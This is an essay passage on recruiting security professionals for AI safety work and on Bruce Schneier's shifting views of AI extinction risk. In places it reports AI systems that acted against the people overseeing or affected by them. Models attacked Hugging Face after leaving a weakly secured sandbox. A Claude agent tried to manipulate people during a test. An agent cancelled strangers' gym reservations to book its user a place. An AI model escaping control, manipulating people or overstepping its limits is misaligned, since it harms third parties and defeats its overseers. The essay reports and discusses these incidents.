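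Experienced security people will still have to keep learning about AI. The profile, which 80,000 Hours wrote or revised after June 2026, says that AIs cannot yet carry out sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. This is hard to reconcile with the July break-in at Hugging Face. If advisers who follow AI professionally can fall behind so fast, security engineers with no background in it may be at less of a disadvantage than they fear.

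### Telling a good professional from a plausible one

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral doubts that Mr Topaz could recognise a good security adviser. The idea came from Paul Graham, and a reader traced it to an essay in which Graham discusses the online shops of the 1990s. Many of the shops' founders were business people who hired programmers for their certificates and could not understand why competitors overtook them. Graham doubted that there was a solution, because a founder who wanted a good programmer to help with the hiring would have to recognise one first.

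The former consultant had much the same idea when he tried to explain why anyone paid for his firm's work. He suspected that the companies with the worst security most needed advice and were least able to judge it. If he was right, giving bad advice won't by itself put consultants out of business, since the clients who could recognize it mostly don't hire them. This was only his leading theory, and he had never worked for the well-run companies that he supposed hired other firms.

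Even competent people can disagree about security in ways that confuse an outsider. In the discussion of heads of security, one commenter wanted organisations with powerful AI to use air gaps, which disconnect their networks from the outside world. Another replied that experts in industrial control systems had advised against this, because staff need to move data and will eventually do it with infected USB sticks. He or she also thought AI research needed too much outside data for an air gap to be practical. The first commenter, who had worked on an air-gapped network in the Israeli army, answered that it had blocked USB sticks altogether and provided an official way to transfer data. He added that a defence only has to make an attack very costly, not impossible.

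A chief executive who had met only one of the candidates would probably have been convinced. Both may be right, but about different machines, since stored model weights have to be moved much less often than research data. An executive who knows nothing about networks can still ask each candidate what would make the advice fail and what staff would do if they urgently needed to move a file, because someone who has run such a network will have an answer ready.

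Hackers' usual demand for a proof of concept helps an employer choose an attacker, who can demonstrate a break-in. It helps less with a defender, because a quiet year may mean that she did her job well or that nobody attacked. The commenter who favoured air gaps also warned against spending years learning to attack as preparation for defending, which contradicts the former consultant's advice to become a hacker. The commenter saw attacking and defending as different jobs. Building a security product and running one are also different jobs, as are setting an organisation's policy and getting 100 employees to follow it. An employer who advertises for "a security person" may therefore hire a good professional with the wrong specialty.

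But some of a defender's claims can be tested. The same commenter wanted a head of security who could tell the chief executive, for example, that stealing all of the organisation's intellectual property would currently cost about $100,000. The executive could then pay a separate team $20,000 to try. If the team succeeded, the estimate was much too high. A failed attempt would support the estimate only slightly, since another team might have done better, but the executive would have learned something without having to understand the methods.

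One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue proposed security competitions that would give good practitioners higher status, so that outsiders would know whom to hire. Another objected that success in programming competitions is a poor guide to who makes a good employee. The first reader replied that the competition should measure the mindset directly, but nobody knows how to do that yet. The first reader also mentioned Schneier's proposal to make companies legally liable for flaws in their software. This would give executives a stronger reason to try to recognise talent, but would not help them do it.

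The medical-equipment maker spent years sending a loyal manager to hackers' conferences until he could judge other people's work. The commenter who described the case thought this was the best way for an organisation to acquire such knowledge, but added that it stops working if every company tries it at once, because the newcomers will mostly meet one another. An AI company in a hurry would do better to have an experienced outsider assess candidates for its first security appointment, perhaps through the kind of consultancy one commenter imagined, which would specialise in finding heads of security. Someone would still have to choose the consultancy well, but ten organisations could then use the same one.

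### Schneier on extinction

A security professional may like the work at an AI safety organisation but find the reason for it absurd. Schneier's views are relevant because alignment writers took the phrase "security mindset" from him, although he cannot speak for the whole profession.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier signed it and was surprised by the headlines. Two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered worth taking seriously without panic, and admitted that he should have focused on "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group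 statements.

He had two reasons for being less worried. He agreed with three of the statement's critics that the harm AI was already doing deserved more weight. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects merely annoying machines to arrive long before malevolent ones, so people will see the danger coming. The second reason looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI failed to act on weeks of warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

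Other security figures signed too. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong post about the document, lists Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. Dawn Song, whom 80,000 Hours names among the leading researchers in AI security, also signed. The post calls Schneier's explanation "something like a retraction" and points out that the statement attracted so many names because it said so little. Without a similar explanation from Hellman or Song, their signatures are weak evidence of what either believes.

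Schneier was harsher that September in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), written with Nathan Sanders, a frequent co-author. They called people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity "doomsayers". They described effective altruism as "radical" and warned that a dogmatic believer in long-termism, which gives great weight to the far future, would sacrifice people alive today to prevent a prophesied catastrophe. They did not want to dismiss the doomsayers' scenarios outright, but they feared that discussing them would distract lawmakers from racist policing, surveillance and the power of large companies.

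Much of the essay is about the doomsayers' motives and associates, including the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Apart from Brooks's point, little of it is about whether the doomsayers are right. A security professional who learned about effective altruism from the essay would probably be wary of a recruiter from the movement, and few recruiters could overcome that wariness by explaining AI better.

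Two years later Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes him as calling the book "sober" and the risks "very real", and as urging "both skeptics and believers" to understand its arguments. This surprised readers who remembered the 2023 essays. One long-time reader of his blog would have described him as scornful of worries about extinction or alignment. The endorsement recommends understanding the arguments but does not accept the conclusion, so it is consistent with the view of a sceptic who thinks the book deserves an answer.

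The attack on Hugging Face brought him closer to the alignment writers. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he described the models as genies that grant wishes in ways people did not expect or want. He expects the problem to continue however carefully people word their instructions, because they always leave something unsaid when they state a goal. His examples include the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paper clips and uses up the world's resources to do it. He and Sanders had listed the same idea among the doomsayers' science fiction in 2023, but he now used it to explain a real event.

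In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan added the case of an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. They proposed a "Genie coefficient" (archived in Schneier's *Essays*, 2026) to measure the gap between what people ask an AI to do and what they mean. That gap is very nearly the problem of alignment, and Schneier approached it through security incidents without having to accept any forecast of extinction.

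Schneier still wants different remedies. He considers all attempts at control "futile", including a pause in research, mandatory kill switches and limits on who may use a model. Most such rules apply in only one country, and anyone can run an openly published model without its maker's restrictions. He therefore wants defenders to have the most capable AI available. When Bouček asked him in *Bruce Schneier* (2026) which single measure he would introduce worldwide, he answered, "Break up the tech monopolies." Having smaller companies build a superintelligence would do little to reassure someone who expects it to kill everyone.

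Schneier argues against a pause partly because regulation would have to be global, and he writes that this feels impossible in today's world. If governments did agree, his objection that national rules do not reach foreign models would largely disappear, although copies that people had already downloaded would remain. An advocate of a pause can therefore accept much of what he says about genies and disagree with him mainly about whether global regulation is possible.

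### What has become easier since 2024

Real incidents have given security professionals and effective-altruist recruiters something to discuss besides existential risk. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) is a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, which 80,000 Hours recommends for work on AI governance. It places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale. In one of them, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during a test that the British government's AI Security Institute had permitted. The report raises questions about monitoring and disclosure rules, which security teams already deal with in other settings.

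Several readers of Schneier's blog rejected this framing and thought that OpenAI had simply failed at security. One wrote that a secure sandbox would have held the models, and another that the people in charge had left a live internet cable within reach. A third denied that the models had thought or intended anything. Someone replied that nobody should be surprised if OpenAI was bad at security, but that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was remarkable. OpenAI's own investigation later confirmed much of what the first two readers wrote.

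Recruiters also ask for less commitment to the cause than they used to. 80,000 Hours describes AI security as largely conventional work using familiar methods, and says that even non-profits can pay about as much as other security jobs. It mentions a community with a shared social purpose, but tells readers that they can do their job and avoid thinking about it outside working hours. It still lists a focus on catastrophic risks as helpful. An engineer who doubts that AI will cause extinction but wants to stop a foreign government from stealing a model should find this easier to accept than the older advice.

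She may still find the job lonely. According to the profile, many of these organisations are small and have few staff with practical security experience, so she should expect to set her own direction and get little feedback on her work.
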